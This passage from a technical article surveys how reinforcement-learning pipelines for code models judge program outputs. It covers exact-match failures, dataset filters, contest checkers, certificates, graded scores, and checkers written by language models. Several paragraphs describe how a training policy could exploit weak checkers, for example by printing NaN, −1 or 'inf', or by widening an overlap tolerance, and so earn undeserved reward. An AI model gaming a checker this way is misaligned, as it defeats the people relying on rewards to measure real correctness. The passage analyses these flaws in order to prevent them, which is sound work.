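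The 59% failure rate in *ScaleBox* therefore mixes several causes. A second figure from the paper is more informative because it includes a checker's verdict. From the same collection, the team selected 26,000 problems with at least five tests, and a different model flagged 2,800 of them. On 1,200 of these (43%), the reference solution failed exact match but passed a checker written by a language model, which is evidence that the solution was right and exact match was wrong. The two percentages come from different models and selections, so the gap between them doesn't measure the number of wrong tests. Even at 43%, exact match rejects a known solution to a large share of the flagged problems.

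Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* when they rebuilt the tests of CodeContests, the dataset DeepMind released with AlphaCode. When a supposedly correct human solution failed a new test, the test might be invalid, the solution mislabeled, or the problem unsuitable. They filtered all three, reducing 12,275 problems to 2,723, and kept a generated test only if human solutions agreed on the output.

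AlphaCode had used a strict version of this rule, keeping a generated input only if 30 correct solutions all printed the same output. If 90% of correct programs share a tie-breaking rule, 30 of them agree on an input with several valid outputs only about 4% of the time. Agreement filters are therefore good at removing inputs that would cause false negatives. However, the remaining inputs mostly have a single valid output, and tests on these inputs can miss faulty programs, as in the scheduling example.

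Some recent work still makes the assumption behind exact match. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained on about 12,200 CodeContests problems and stated that all correct submissions to a problem produce identical outputs. AlphaCode's count for the validation problems in the same dataset makes that claim very doubtful.

### Leaving the problems out

Many teams respond by discarding every problem that exact match can't judge. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, an NVIDIA project that trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed interactive problems and problems with several solutions to minimize false negative rewards. They also removed problems with wrong or weak tests and problems that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts, leaving 8,520 problems.

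They supported this policy with an experiment in which the model stopped improving at a lower level when they mixed in problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed. This is good evidence against training on faulty rewards in general, but weaker evidence about problems with several correct answers, because the team chose the added problems for their suspect tests.

Later projects can inherit such a filter along with the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from the *AceReason-Nemotron* corpus, again excluded problems that need a checker or an interactor, and kept 9,800 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) drew on that corpus in turn and kept 3,500 problems after removing those that GPT-OSS-120B solved in all eight attempts.

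*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TestCase-Eval, a set of 500 Codeforces problems for measuring how well models write tests. The benchmark excludes all problems that need a checker, because several valid outputs can make offline evaluation inconsistent. The paper's example is a problem that asks for four sticks that form an isosceles trapezoid. Sorting the four lengths would remove differences in order, but several trapezoids may still be possible.

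Yang and colleagues then ran ten correct human solutions to each remaining problem and required identical outputs. This catches some problems that the first step missed, but not all. If 90% of correct programs choose their output for an input by the same rule, ten programs would still agree about 35% of the time. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), another benchmark for test generation, removed 42 problems that needed special judging. *VIBEPASS* (2026), a benchmark built around faulty programs, dropped problems with interactive judges or approximate outputs, and any whose tests listed different outputs for the same input.

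Other filters remove only some of these problems. *DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) kept 24,000 problems whose official solutions passed all the stored tests. This removes many wrong tests, but it doesn't establish that the output is unique. A problem with several correct outputs passes this filter if the official solution prints the stored ones, and exact match then rejects correct programs that break ties differently. In the *ScaleBox* audit, 41% of the reference solutions to flagged problems passed exact match, so a filter like this would have kept roughly 2,100 of those problems. *DeepCoder* also limited each problem to the 15 tests with the longest inputs, which tend to have more valid outputs in tasks such as scheduling.

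Difficulty filters can make this worse. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, sampled four programs per problem and removed the problems that all four solved. This is sensible for problems with one correct output, but it can also keep a problem with several correct outputs that looks difficult only because the policy's correct programs break ties in different ways.

Filtering problems by difficulty can increase the share that have overlooked correct answers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 problems have several correct answers that no one noticed, and a difficulty filter removes 65% of the other 9,800 but none of the 200. The share of problems with unreliable rewards then rises from 2% to 5.5%.

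### What training loses

Discarding problems with several correct outputs lets developers use one comparison routine for the whole dataset, and a rejection no longer depends on how the program broke ties. It also avoids the need for checkers, which can contain errors. *CodeHacker* found a weak checker even for the simple digit problem. Developers also have problems to spare if 3,500 are enough for a model like the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. Leaving out a quarter of the available problems may be reasonable for a team that wants a reliable training run soon.

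But this filter mostly removes constructive problems, which ask for an object such as a path, a schedule or an assignment. *AutoCode* (2025), a system in which language models write contest problems, gives "any valid path in a graph" as a typical case that needs a checker. Problems that ask for a count or an optimal value all pass the filter. Constructive problems pass mainly when the statement demands a canonical answer, such as the smallest valid order.

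Rewriting these problems so that each has only one correct output can remove the skill they test, as with the shortest route. In the AtCoder problem, the whole difficulty is finding a formula that produces a suitable A and M. If the setter asked only whether such a pair exists, the answer would be YES for every N. The digit problem would also become trivial, because every string of at least two digits can be split.

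The size of this loss is unknown. A model may learn to construct objects from its earlier training on human code, and training on problems with one correct output may teach part of that skill. LiveCodeBench and TestCase-Eval can't measure the loss because they leave out the same kinds of problem. *CodeElo* can include them because it submits programs to Codeforces, which has its own checkers. A direct test would train one model only on problems with one correct output and another on a mixture that includes problems with reliable checkers, then compare the two on constructive problems. *ScaleBox* compared training with checkers to training with exact match on the same problems, so its results don't show the effect of discarding problems with several correct outputs.

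Keeping the problems requires someone to supply checkers. *Beyond the Verdict* used six handwritten ones. Writing checkers by hand for about 5,000 flagged problems would be a very large job, and Zheng and colleagues had language models write them instead.

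## How a checker decides whether an output is valid

A checker is usually a short program, but it must handle anything a faulty submission might print, including nothing. Programming contests have settled on conventions for what a checker reads and reports, and their organizers have learned which mistakes to expect. A training system can reuse these conventions and this experience, with a few changes because no human judge oversees the checking.

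### Three streams and five verdicts

Many contest sites use testlib, a C++ library for writing checkers. OI Wiki's *Special Judge*, a Chinese guide for problem setters, lists Codeforces among the sites that require it. A testlib checker reads the test input, the submitted output and the reference output, also called the jury's answer. CPLib's *Checker*, the manual for a similar library, divides checking into two steps. The checker first uses the input to decide whether the submitted output is valid, then decides whether it is equivalent to the reference output. Some problems need only one of these steps.

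In the guide *[testlib] Checkers*, Zlobober (2015) lists five verdicts that a checker can return.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The output is correct, follows the format and is optimal if the problem requires that |
| Wrong answer | The output is incorrect |
| Presentation error | The output doesn't follow the required format |
| Partially correct | The output earns a score, a whole number from 0 to 200 |
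| Fail | The checker had an internal error, the reference output is wrong, or the submission found a better answer than the reference |

Codeforces is replacing "presentation error" with "wrong answer" because the two are hard to tell apart. If a program prints three numbers instead of four, the fault could be in its algorithm or its printing. The distinction doesn't affect a reward of 0 or 1, since both verdicts give 0.

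A "fail" verdict means there is a problem with the judges' work rather than the contestant's. In a contest it prompts someone to investigate, but in a training run it can occur when nobody is available and thousands of rollouts need rewards. A reward of 0 is a false negative if the program beat the reference, and a reward of 1 may be a false positive if the checker crashed. It is safer to leave the problem out of the update and put it on a list for repair. A system that only records "accepted" or "not accepted" can't do this, because it treats a broken problem as a wrong program.

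### A checker for the scheduling problem

The scheduling problem from the first section needs only the validity step. This pseudocode checks a proposed order of n tasks with m edges:

```
read n and m from the input
for i = 1 to n:
    v = next integer in the submitted output
    if there is no such integer, or v < 1, or v > n: reject
    if position[v] already has a value: reject
    position[v] = i
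for each edge (a, b) in the input:
    if position[a] > position[b]: reject
if the submitted output contains any more text: reject
accept
```

The first loop reads n labels between 1 and n and allows no repeats, so every task must appear exactly once. The second loop compares positions. The checker never opens the reference output.

Take the four-task input again, with edges (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4), and three possible outputs:

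- "1 3 2 4" puts task 1 in position 1, task 3 in position 2, task 2 in position 3 and task 4 in position 4. All four edges run from a lower position to a higher one, so the checker accepts.
- "1 2 4 3" passes the first loop, but task 3 is in position 4 and task 4 is in position 3. The edge (3, 4) fails and the checker rejects.
- "1 2 2 4" fails in the first loop, when the checker reads task 2 again.

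The checker needs the test for repeats because an output that leaves out a task can still satisfy every edge. Suppose the positions start at zero and a program prints "2 2 3 4". Task 1 keeps position 0, which is lower than every other position, so both of its edges pass. The other two edges pass as well, so without the test the checker would accept a schedule that leaves out the task all the others depend on.

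Without the range test, a program that prints 1000000000 could make the checker write outside its array and crash. The final test rejects output that contains anything else after a valid order. According to OI Wiki, only testlib makes this test convenient, and almost nobody enforces exact spacing, such as requiring a space where a program printed a line break.

The guide also warns checker writers to confirm that every read succeeded. In C, a failed read leaves the variable as it was. If a checker sets a variable to zero and then tries to read the submitted answer into it, a program that prints nothing passes every test whose answer is 0.

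The checker handles each label and each edge once, so its running time is proportional to n + m. With 100,000 tasks and 200,000 edges, that is about 300,000 simple steps. Finding an order also takes time proportional to n + m, so the checker isn't fundamentally faster than a solver here.

### When any optimal answer will do

In many problems, any shortest route or any cheapest assignment is a correct answer. The usual checker takes only the optimal value from the reference output, as with the traveling-salesman tour, and computes everything else from the input and the submission.

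The testlib guide on Codeforces gives an example in which the program must find a heaviest path between two points of a network without visiting any point twice. In the sample input, three such paths lead from point 1 to point 4:

| Path | Total weight |
|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 8 |

The guide presents one obvious checker as a bad one. It validates the submitted path, computes the weights of the submitted and reference paths, and rejects the submission if they differ. Suppose a bug makes the reference solution store the path 1, 2, 4, which has weight 6. The checker would then reject a correct program that prints 1, 3, 4, which has weight 8, and accept programs with the same bug as the reference. In training, it would penalize the policy's best programs on the inputs that are too hard for the reference solution.

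The guide's better version uses one function to read and validate a path from either stream. It returns "wrong answer" if the submitted path is invalid and "fail" if the reference path is invalid. If both paths are valid, the checker compares their weights and returns "wrong answer" if the submission is lighter, "accepted" if they are equal, and "fail" if the submission is heavier.

Sharing the function also prevents a less visible bug. The bad checker looks up each connection of the reference path in a C++ map without testing that the connection exists. If the connection is missing, the lookup adds it with weight zero. An invalid reference path would thus add a nonexistent connection to the checker's copy of the network, and a submission could then use it.

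Even the better version relies on the reference to determine what is optimal. If the reference and the submission both output the path of weight 6, the checker accepts a wrong answer. Some problems also require the program to print the optimal value above the object. The checker then has to recompute the value from the object, or it could accept a program that prints the right length above a longer route.

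### When there may be no answer

Problems also commonly ask a program to print a suitable object, or −1 if none exists. An answer of −1 is harder to check because it includes no proof that a schedule, for example, is impossible, whereas a valid schedule proves that one exists. A careful checker treats the combinations as follows.

| Reference output | Submitted output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | Accepted |
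| −1 | Valid object | Fail, because the reference is wrong |
| −1 | Invalid object | Wrong answer |
| Valid object | −1 | Wrong answer |
| Valid object | Valid object | Accepted |
| Invalid object | Anything | Fail |

A checker should validate any submitted object before comparing the output with the reference answer. Some checkers look at the reference first and, if it is −1 (meaning no valid object exists), reject everything except −1. If the reference solution missed an object that exists, such a checker rejects every correct program and accepts the programs that stopped searching too early, which teaches the policy to print −1 on hard inputs.

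That leaves the case where both outputs are −1 and both are wrong. For the scheduling problem, the checker can search for circular prerequisites itself, which takes about as long as finding an order. For harder problems, it needs evidence that no object exists, such as a certificate.

### Comparing real numbers

Programs that compute with decimals rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round after each operation and different programs do the operations in a different order. The standard remedy is to accept a submitted number p if it is close enough to the reference number j in absolute or relative terms:

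|p − j| ≤ ε × max(1, |j|)

The tolerance ε is a small number that the problem statement should give. For reference values between −1 and 1 the rule limits the absolute error to ε. For larger values it limits the error relative to j. With ε = 10⁻⁶ it works out like this:

| Reference j | Submitted p | Error | Largest error allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 2,000,001 | 1 | 2 | Accept |
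| 50 | 50.001 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | Reject |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001005 | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | Accept |

A purely absolute limit would reject the first row, although the number is right to six significant digits. A purely relative limit would reject the last row, where the error is half a percent of a tiny number, and would require an exact match whenever the reference is zero. Under the combined rule, a program that always prints 0 passes every test whose answer is smaller than ε, so a setter who asks for small probabilities has to choose inputs with larger answers or ask for a different quantity, such as the logarithm.

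Some checkers use other rules. The sample checkers in OI Wiki accept any absolute difference below 0.001. The contest system DOMjudge has a built-in comparison with a tolerance setting, so a problem may need no custom code. Numerical libraries often add separate absolute and relative tolerances: |p − j| ≤ atol + rtol × |j|. With atol = 0.0005 and rtol = 0.001, a reference value of j = 2 allows an error of 0.0025.

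The worst mistake in this area is accepting NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is smaller than, equal to or larger than a number is false. A checker that rejects an output if the error is greater than the limit, and otherwise accepts it, therefore accepts NaN, because the error is also NaN and the test for rejection is false. Accepting an output only if the error is at most the limit fixes this. OI Wiki warns that a careless comparison lets a program pass by printing NaN. A policy might discover this through an accidental division by zero, and the reward would then reinforce printing NaN.

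Infinity causes a similar problem if the checker scales the tolerance by the submitted number instead of the reference. If a program prints "inf", the error and the tolerance are both infinite, and the checker accepts the output because it only requires the error to be at most the tolerance.

### Certificates

A checker still relies on the reference solution if it uses that solution's optimal value or accepts "−1". Computer scientists have studied how to check a program's answer without a trusted second program, and their methods show how much of this reliance can be avoided.

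Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of checkers that run the program under test on extra inputs related to the original one. One of their checkers is for graph isomorphism, where two networks match if some relabeling makes them identical. If the program answers that networks G and H don't match, the checker picks one of them at random, randomly relabels it, and runs the program on the relabeled network and G. A correct program answers "yes" whenever the checker picked G and "no" whenever it picked H. If G and H do match, their relabeled copies can't be told apart, so the program's answer can't depend on which network was picked, and it fails this test half the time. After twenty rounds, a wrong "no" gets through with probability below one in a million. If the program answers that G and H match, the checker uses further calls to build the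 relabeling point by point and then tests it directly.

An ordinary contest checker can't compare a program's outputs on related inputs because it receives only one output. A training sandbox could, since it holds the submitted program and can run it on any input the checker supplies. A program that answers the original question correctly might fail on a related input, but rejecting it would still be fair because it gives a wrong answer for that input.

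*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that print extra output to make their answers easy to check. A certifying algorithm reads an input x and returns an answer y with a certificate w, also called a witness. The checker reads x, y and w, and accepts if w proves that y is correct for x.

Their introductory example is testing whether a network is bipartite, meaning that one can color every point red or green so that each connection joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program prints yes or no, and neither word tells the user much. A certifying program also prints evidence:

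- If the answer is yes, the certificate is the coloring. The checker goes through the connections and confirms that each has two differently colored ends.
- If the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of connections. Colors have to alternate around a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colors. The checker confirms that the loop closes, that its length is odd and that all its connections exist.

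Four points joined in a square form a bipartite graph, with opposite corners the same color. Adding a diagonal creates a triangle, and its three edges prove that no two-coloring works.

The usual coloring method can produce these certificates with one small addition, a record of which neighbor each new point was colored from. The method colors one point red in each separate piece of the network, then works outward, giving each uncolored neighbor the opposite color. If both ends of a connection have the same color, the program traces each end back through the records until the two trails meet. The trails and that connection form an odd cycle.

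The user only needs to know why an odd cycle rules out a coloring, not why every network that isn't bipartite contains one. Mehlhorn's slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, turn this into general conditions. A witness for an answer must exist exactly when the answer is correct, the proof that a witness implies correctness must be elementary, and deciding whether something is a witness must be trivial. The checker should have a simple structure and run in linear time.

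Certificates can also let a checker prove that an answer is optimal without a reference output. Suppose a road network has these lengths: S–A 2, S–B 5, A–B 1, A–T 7 and B–T 3. A program outputs S–A–B–T, with length 6, as the shortest route from S to T. As a certificate, it also gives each town a number: 0 for S, 2 for A, 3 for B and 6 for T. The checker confirms that the numbers at the two ends of each road differ by no more than the road's length. Along any route from S to T, the number must rise from 0 to 6, and each road can raise it by at most its own length, so no route is shorter than 6.

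McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for shortest paths, maximum flows and most other topics in an introductory algorithms course. A bug in the module for drawing networks without crossings in LEDA, a C++ library of algorithms, convinced Mehlhorn and Näher that such libraries should certify their answers. McConnell and colleagues also prove that every deterministic program already proved correct has a version of about the same speed that is certifying in a weak sense. The construction is artificial, so it doesn't help a dataset builder much. No convenient certificate is known for many hard problems, such as counting perfect matchings or finding the shortest traveling-salesman tour.

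A dataset builder can use certificates in two ways. The first is to require them in the problem statement. If a yes/no question also requires a coloring or an odd cycle, the policy can almost never pass by guessing, though it has to write more. The second is to have only the reference solution print them. For example, a reference that prints −1 for a scheduling input could also print the circular prerequisites, which the builder would check once before training starts. The problem statement stays the same, and the checker can safely accept −1 when the reference also printed −1.

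### Correct on this input

A certificate proves that one output is right for one input, but neither it nor any other checker proves that the program is correct. A grant abstract on program checking, listed on Grantome, contrasts checking with formal verification, which establishes correctness on all inputs before the program runs.

This matters little to the user of a certifying library, because the checker runs every time the user needs an answer, so a bug can't go unnoticed. In training, the checker runs on only a few dozen test inputs, and those verdicts determine the reward for the whole program. A wrong program, like the one that always prints the tasks in increasing order, can therefore pass unless a test input exposes it.

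Inputs are easier to add when the checker needs no reference output. Ordinary testing requires someone to know the right answer for each input in advance, but McConnell and colleagues point out that a certifying program can be tested on every input. For the scheduling problem, a builder could generate thousands of random valid inputs without running a reference solution.

The checker must also be trustworthy. Checkers are usually much simpler than the programs they check, so it is more realistic to inspect one closely or even prove it correct with a computer.

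### Scores instead of acceptance

For some problems nobody knows the best answer, so the checker has no optimal value to compare with the output. For example, we may not know the smallest box that can hold a set of irregular shapes. A checker can still test that a packing is valid and then score it by how little space it wastes. Testlib's "partially correct" verdict can include this score.

Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCS*, built a benchmark from problems of this type. It began with 156 problems, 107 of them adapted from programming contests and 49 from computer science research, and the version of *FrontierCS* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 has 240. Each problem comes with a trivial baseline solution and an expert's reference solution. An invalid output scores 0, as does a program that exceeds the time or memory limit. For valid outputs, a typical formula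 is

score = 100 × clamp((v − v_base) / (v_ref − v_base), 0, 1),

where v is the value of the submitted output, v_base that of the baseline and v_ref that of the reference. The clamp raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1.

One problem lists N countries and the pairs of them that share a border. The program has to draw a map on a K × K grid in which exactly those pairs touch. The score falls from 100 at a K/N ratio of 1.5, which the only known expert method achieves, to 0 at a ratio of 6. For an example with five countries, the expert's grid had side 7 and GPT-5's had side 15. The ratios are 1.4 and 3, so the expert's map gets 100 points and GPT-5's gets 100 × (6 − 3)/(6 − 1.5), or about 67. A pass/fail checker would accept both maps if it only tested validity, or reject GPT-5's if it required the expert's ratio.

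#### What a graded reward gains

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a suite of algorithm-design tasks for AI agents, gives the main argument for graded rewards. A pass/fail result doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so a training algorithm can't learn from the differences among submissions that miss the threshold, which are the majority on most tasks. In GRPO, for example, if eight valid packings are all worse than the reference, a pass/fail reward gives them all the same value and the group contributes nothing to training. Graded scores give the tighter packings positive advantages.

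An experiment by Mang and colleagues shows how much information a threshold can discard. On a shape-packing problem, GPT-5 wrote invalid programs in about 30% of attempts and scored between 20 and 70 in the rest. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to keep the box in a two-dimensional array, about 10% of attempts scored zero and nearly 80% scored between 80 and 85. The programs had become much better, but a reward for validity alone would have risen only modestly, and a reward for matching the expert would probably not have changed.

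Scores can also guide a search. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises programs based on their scores. With GPT-5 on 172 *FrontierCS* problems, a single call had a mean score of 20.6 and a median of 0, while *AdaEvolve* reached a mean of 61.3 and a median of 75.2 with 50 calls. Three other search methods with the same model and number of calls had means between 43.0 and 50.8, so the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement. *EvoX* (2026), a related method, reached a mean of 62.6 on 172 problems. The later *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) reports 65.4, but on only 30 problems. All of these methods search for good programs without changing the model's weights. Their results make it plausible that the scores would also help in training, but don't test it.

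A graded score can measure real improvement, because a packing that wastes less space is a better packing. The share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress, and Li, Liu and colleagues got no benefit from giving partial credit for it. But graded scores can also misjudge which program is closer to a good solution. A simple greedy program might score 60 and have no room for improvement, while a half-finished version of a much better method prints an invalid packing and scores 0.

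#### What it risks

A graded reward can favor safe programs over riskier ones that sometimes score much higher. Suppose one approach always scores 40, and a more ambitious one scores 90 in four attempts out of ten and 0 in the rest. The ambitious approach averages 36, so a reward equal to the score slightly favors the safe one. A pass/fail reward with a threshold of 80 strongly favors the ambitious one. Neither preference is wrong in general, but whoever writes the reward formula chooses between them, perhaps without noticing.

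Formulas also have flat stretches where a better output doesn't score higher. The clamp creates one at each end, and the median of 0 for single GPT-5 calls means that at least half of the problems gave no credit. Another *FrontierCS* problem asks for the smallest square that can hold n unit squares. Its formula gives 95 points for matching the best known result and reserves the last 5 for beating it, which sensibly leaves room for discoveries. But a multiplier of 1.1 gives a program the full 95 points for closing about 91% of the gap between a naive packing and the record. For ten squares, the naive side length is 4 and the record is 3.707, so every side length from 3.707 to about 3.73 gets the same score. *AI4AI-Bench* tries to avoid such stretches with a strictly increasing function of quality, anchored at the score of an uninformed guess, the baseline and the best attainable value.

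GRPO can also magnify small score differences because it divides by the standard deviation. If seven programs score 61 and one scores 62, the best gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as for one success and seven failures. A one-point difference may be due to chance if the score depends on measured speed, as in the *FrontierCS* problems on GPU code, where the score is the percentage of running time saved over a baseline. Rerunning the same program can then change its reward, and GRPO may treat the change as a real difference in quality. *FrontierCS* avoids this on most of its contest-style problems by setting a time limit and leaving running time out of the score.

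A graded reward also makes errors in the validity check more dangerous. A program that exploits a loophole can outscore the correct programs in its group, whereas a pass/fail reward would give them all 1. For example, if a packing checker lets shapes overlap slightly to allow for rounding, a program can use that allowance to shrink the box, and a larger loophole brings a higher score. Capping the reward at the expert's level limits the damage but also removes the incentive to beat the expert.

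The choice of threshold also matters for pass/fail rewards. In the December 2025 results on contest-style problems, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the trivial baseline on 54% of problems and Grok 4 on 15%, yet their mean scores were almost the same, at 15.0 and 13.7. The two models would therefore earn very different average rewards if the reward were for beating the baseline, but similar ones if it were the score itself.

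Mang and colleagues propose their scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, but their experiments only test existing models. The successor benchmark, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), returned to pass/fail scoring. A run passes only if its final submission beats the human reference on every metric and every held-out workload, so an agent can't make up for slow code with accuracy or pass by tuning its code to the visible tests. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 of the 48 tasks (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). At that success rate, a strict threshold separates strong agents well. If a model passes almost none of the tasks, every attempt in most groups would fail, leaving very little training signal.

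## Checkers written by language models

Contest sites publish their problem statements, and often contestants' solutions too, but rarely the programs that judge the outputs. A dataset builder who wants to keep problems with several correct outputs must reconstruct these checkers from the statements. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 programming problems have a public statement and a known solution. If a quarter of these problems accept several outputs, as on Codeforces, about 25,000 need custom checkers. Several projects now use language models to write the checkers.

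### From statement to checker

The projects follow much the same steps. A model reads the problem statement and decides whether exact match is enough. If it isn't, the model writes a checker. The system then runs the checker on a few outputs with known verdicts and sends any errors back to the model to fix the checker.

The first decision depends mostly on the statement's wording. Zheng and colleagues also ask the model for its confidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 0.9 for clear wording, to filter out doubtful cases. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Its instructions also tell the model to write a checker if correct outputs can differ in spacing or line order.

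If the model treats a problem with several correct answers as having only one, the verifier falls back on exact match. This mistake is hard to catch later because exact match accepts the reference output and rejects an empty one, and so passes the simplest tests of a checker.

Wang and colleagues avoid new code where they can. If the model decides that a problem has one answer, it picks from eight stock checkers. These compare ordinary integers, very large integers, words separated by spaces, yes/no answers in any letter case, decimals within 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, or the full text including spaces. Choosing a checker is easier than writing one, but a wrong choice can still cause wrong verdicts. For example, the 10⁻⁴ checker accepts imprecise answers to a problem that requires 10⁻⁹, and the full-text checker rejects a correct program for one extra space.

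The model writes a new checker only for problems with several valid answers. Wang and colleagues then test the checker by giving it the sample output from the problem statement as both the submission and the reference. This catches checkers that crash or misread the format. However, Wang and colleagues observe that faulty checkers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. The sample test is almost useless for catching that error, because a checker that only compares the two texts passes it. A checker that accepts everything also passes.

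A checker can give the right reward but return the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues show such a checker for a Codeforces problem about a garden, where the program has to connect certain important squares with concrete while killing as few flowers as possible. The program prints the number of flowers killed and a plan of the garden. The checker recomputes the number from the plan and compares it with the reference before testing whether the plan covers and connects the important squares. If a program prints 0 and a plan with no concrete, the checker returns "fail", the verdict for a program that beats the reference, instead of "wrong answer". The reward is 0 either way, but if a training system sets aside every problem with a "fail" verdict for repair, an incorrect program can remove a sound problem from training.

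Zheng and colleagues use Python checkers that exit with status 0 to accept an output and 1 to reject it. Python also exits with status 1 after an ordinary crash, so that status can mean either a wrong output or a broken checker. The *Klear-CodeTest* template receives the input and both outputs as command-line arguments. Linux usually limits one argument to 128 kilobytes, and a network with 100,000 edges takes about ten times that, so large tests must be passed another way.

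### Reviewing and refining the code

Fu and colleagues add a second pass, in which a model reviews the finished checker against the problem statement and corrects it if needed. The prompt covers edge cases, the exact rules of the problem and malformed outputs. To measure the benefit, they took 700 problems that need a checker and generated 100 tests for each. They counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of its tests. The first pass produced 334 valid checkers, and the review raised this to 426, or 61% of the problems. The review is clearly worth the small extra effort, but 274 problems still had no valid checker.

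The 95% threshold is also lenient for a reward that requires a pass on every test. A checker that mishandles four of the 100 inputs counts as valid, but if those inputs stay in the test suite, every correct program gets a reward of 0.

Fu and colleagues report that the second pass mostly added stricter validity checks and more reasonable tolerances, which reduced false positives. The count of valid checkers can reflect that reduction only if the 100 tests include wrong outputs, and they don't say whether the tests do. If all the tests use outputs from correct solutions, a checker that accepts everything gets a perfect score.

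A reviewing model can also misread the problem statement in the same way as the model that wrote the checker. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets outside evidence by running human solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. GPT-5 writes the checker and the program that generates test inputs, then revises its code after seeing which correct solutions the tests rejected and which incorrect ones they accepted. This repeats for up to three rounds, or until the tests accept 95% of the correct solutions and reject 90% of the incorrect ones.

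Hundreds of human solutions produce a much wider range of outputs than the sample in a problem statement. When a correct solution fails, it is hard to tell whether the input is invalid or the checker is too strict. The prompt for improving the inputs tells GPT-5 to replace those on which correct solutions fail. If the checker was too strict, replacing the input removes the evidence of the error without fixing it.

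### With or without the reference output

The projects differ on whether a checker should read the reference output. Zheng and colleagues suggest in their prompt that the checker use it to save computation. Li and colleagues forbid this in the agent system *Solvita*. If the problem has one answer, their checker must recompute it by brute force and compare the result with the submitted output. If it has several, the checker must test the submitted output against each condition in the problem statement.

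Ignoring the reference output avoids its errors but takes more computing time. The prompt allows methods that take n³ or n⁴ steps, on the grounds that checkers run on small data. At 100 million steps per second, the rule of thumb in *Solvita*'s other prompts, n³ steps take about a second for n = 500 and about 116 days for n = 100,000. Programs must therefore be judged another way on the large inputs that expose slow ones. Optimization problems are also difficult, because the prompt requires the checker to confirm that a value is optimal without using a reference output.

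*Solvita* uses its checkers to test its own programs while solving a problem, without changing the language model's weights. Small inputs are often enough for this. Training rewards also have to penalize slow programs, so a training dataset would probably need this kind of checker for small inputs and a reference-based one for large inputs.

#### Exact match first, checker second

*ScaleBox* first compares the submitted output with the reference output, ignoring differences in spacing and small differences between decimals. It accepts the output if they match and runs the checker only if they don't, which avoids starting another program for every matching output.

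This shortcut is safe if the reference output is correct and the comparison treats two texts as equal only when they express the same answer. Any output that matches the reference is then correct. The shortcut also prevents some checker errors, because a checker that is too strict or crashes can't reject a matching output.

If the reference is wrong, the shortcut rewards programs that share its error. In the heaviest-path example from the previous section, a program with the reference solution's bug would match the stored path and pass, even if the checker would have searched for a heavier one. If the comparison allows decimals to differ by 10⁻⁶ but the problem requires 10⁻⁹, the shortcut also accepts imprecise answers that the stricter checker would reject.

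### How accurate the checkers are

Zheng and colleagues tested checkers written by four models on 27 problems from AetherCode, a benchmark drawn from major programming competitions. Each model had up to 20 attempts per problem. The team then compared the valid checkers with human-written ones on 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

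| Model that wrote the checkers | True positive rate | Correct submissions rejected | True negative rate | Incorrect submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 10 | 86.5% | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 10 | 88.5% | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 27 | 86.5% | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 26 | 84.2% | 41 |

All four models wrote checkers that were more likely to accept an incorrect submission than to reject a correct one. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite tendency in their checkers. One possible reason is that Zheng and colleagues discard any checker that rejects a known correct solution, which removes many strict checkers and keeps the lenient ones.

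The sample is too small to rank the models. Each problem has about ten correct submissions, so a single checker that rejected everything could account for all ten rejections in the first row. The rates also cover only the valid checkers, so a pipeline that kept each model's first attempt would probably do worse. But stronger models are now available and may well write better checkers.

#### Fewer false negatives, more false positives

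Compared with exact match, these checkers remove some false negatives but add some false positives. With the *ScaleBox* shortcut, adding a checker can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so the true positive rate cannot fall and the true negative rate cannot rise. When Cai and colleagues replaced string comparison with checkers, the true positive rate rose on every dataset they compared, while the true negative rate fell slightly.

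A rough calculation shows what the exchange can mean on problems with several correct outputs. Assume that exact match accepts 41% of correct programs, the share of reference solutions that passed it in the *ScaleBox* audit, and no incorrect ones. Assume that the checker has DeepSeek-V3.2's rates from the table. The policy writes 1,000 programs:

| Correct programs among the 1,000 | Rewarded by exact match | Rewarded with the checker |
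|---|---|---|
| 500 | 205 correct, 0 incorrect | 450 correct, 67 incorrect |
| 100 | 41 correct, 0 incorrect | 90 correct, 121 incorrect |

In both rows the checker more than doubles the number of correct programs that earn a reward. But when the policy is usually wrong, more than half of the rewards go to incorrect programs. The second row probably overstates this problem, because many of a weak policy's programs crash or time out, and no checker can accept those. The two sets of rates also come from different problems.

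### How to test a checker

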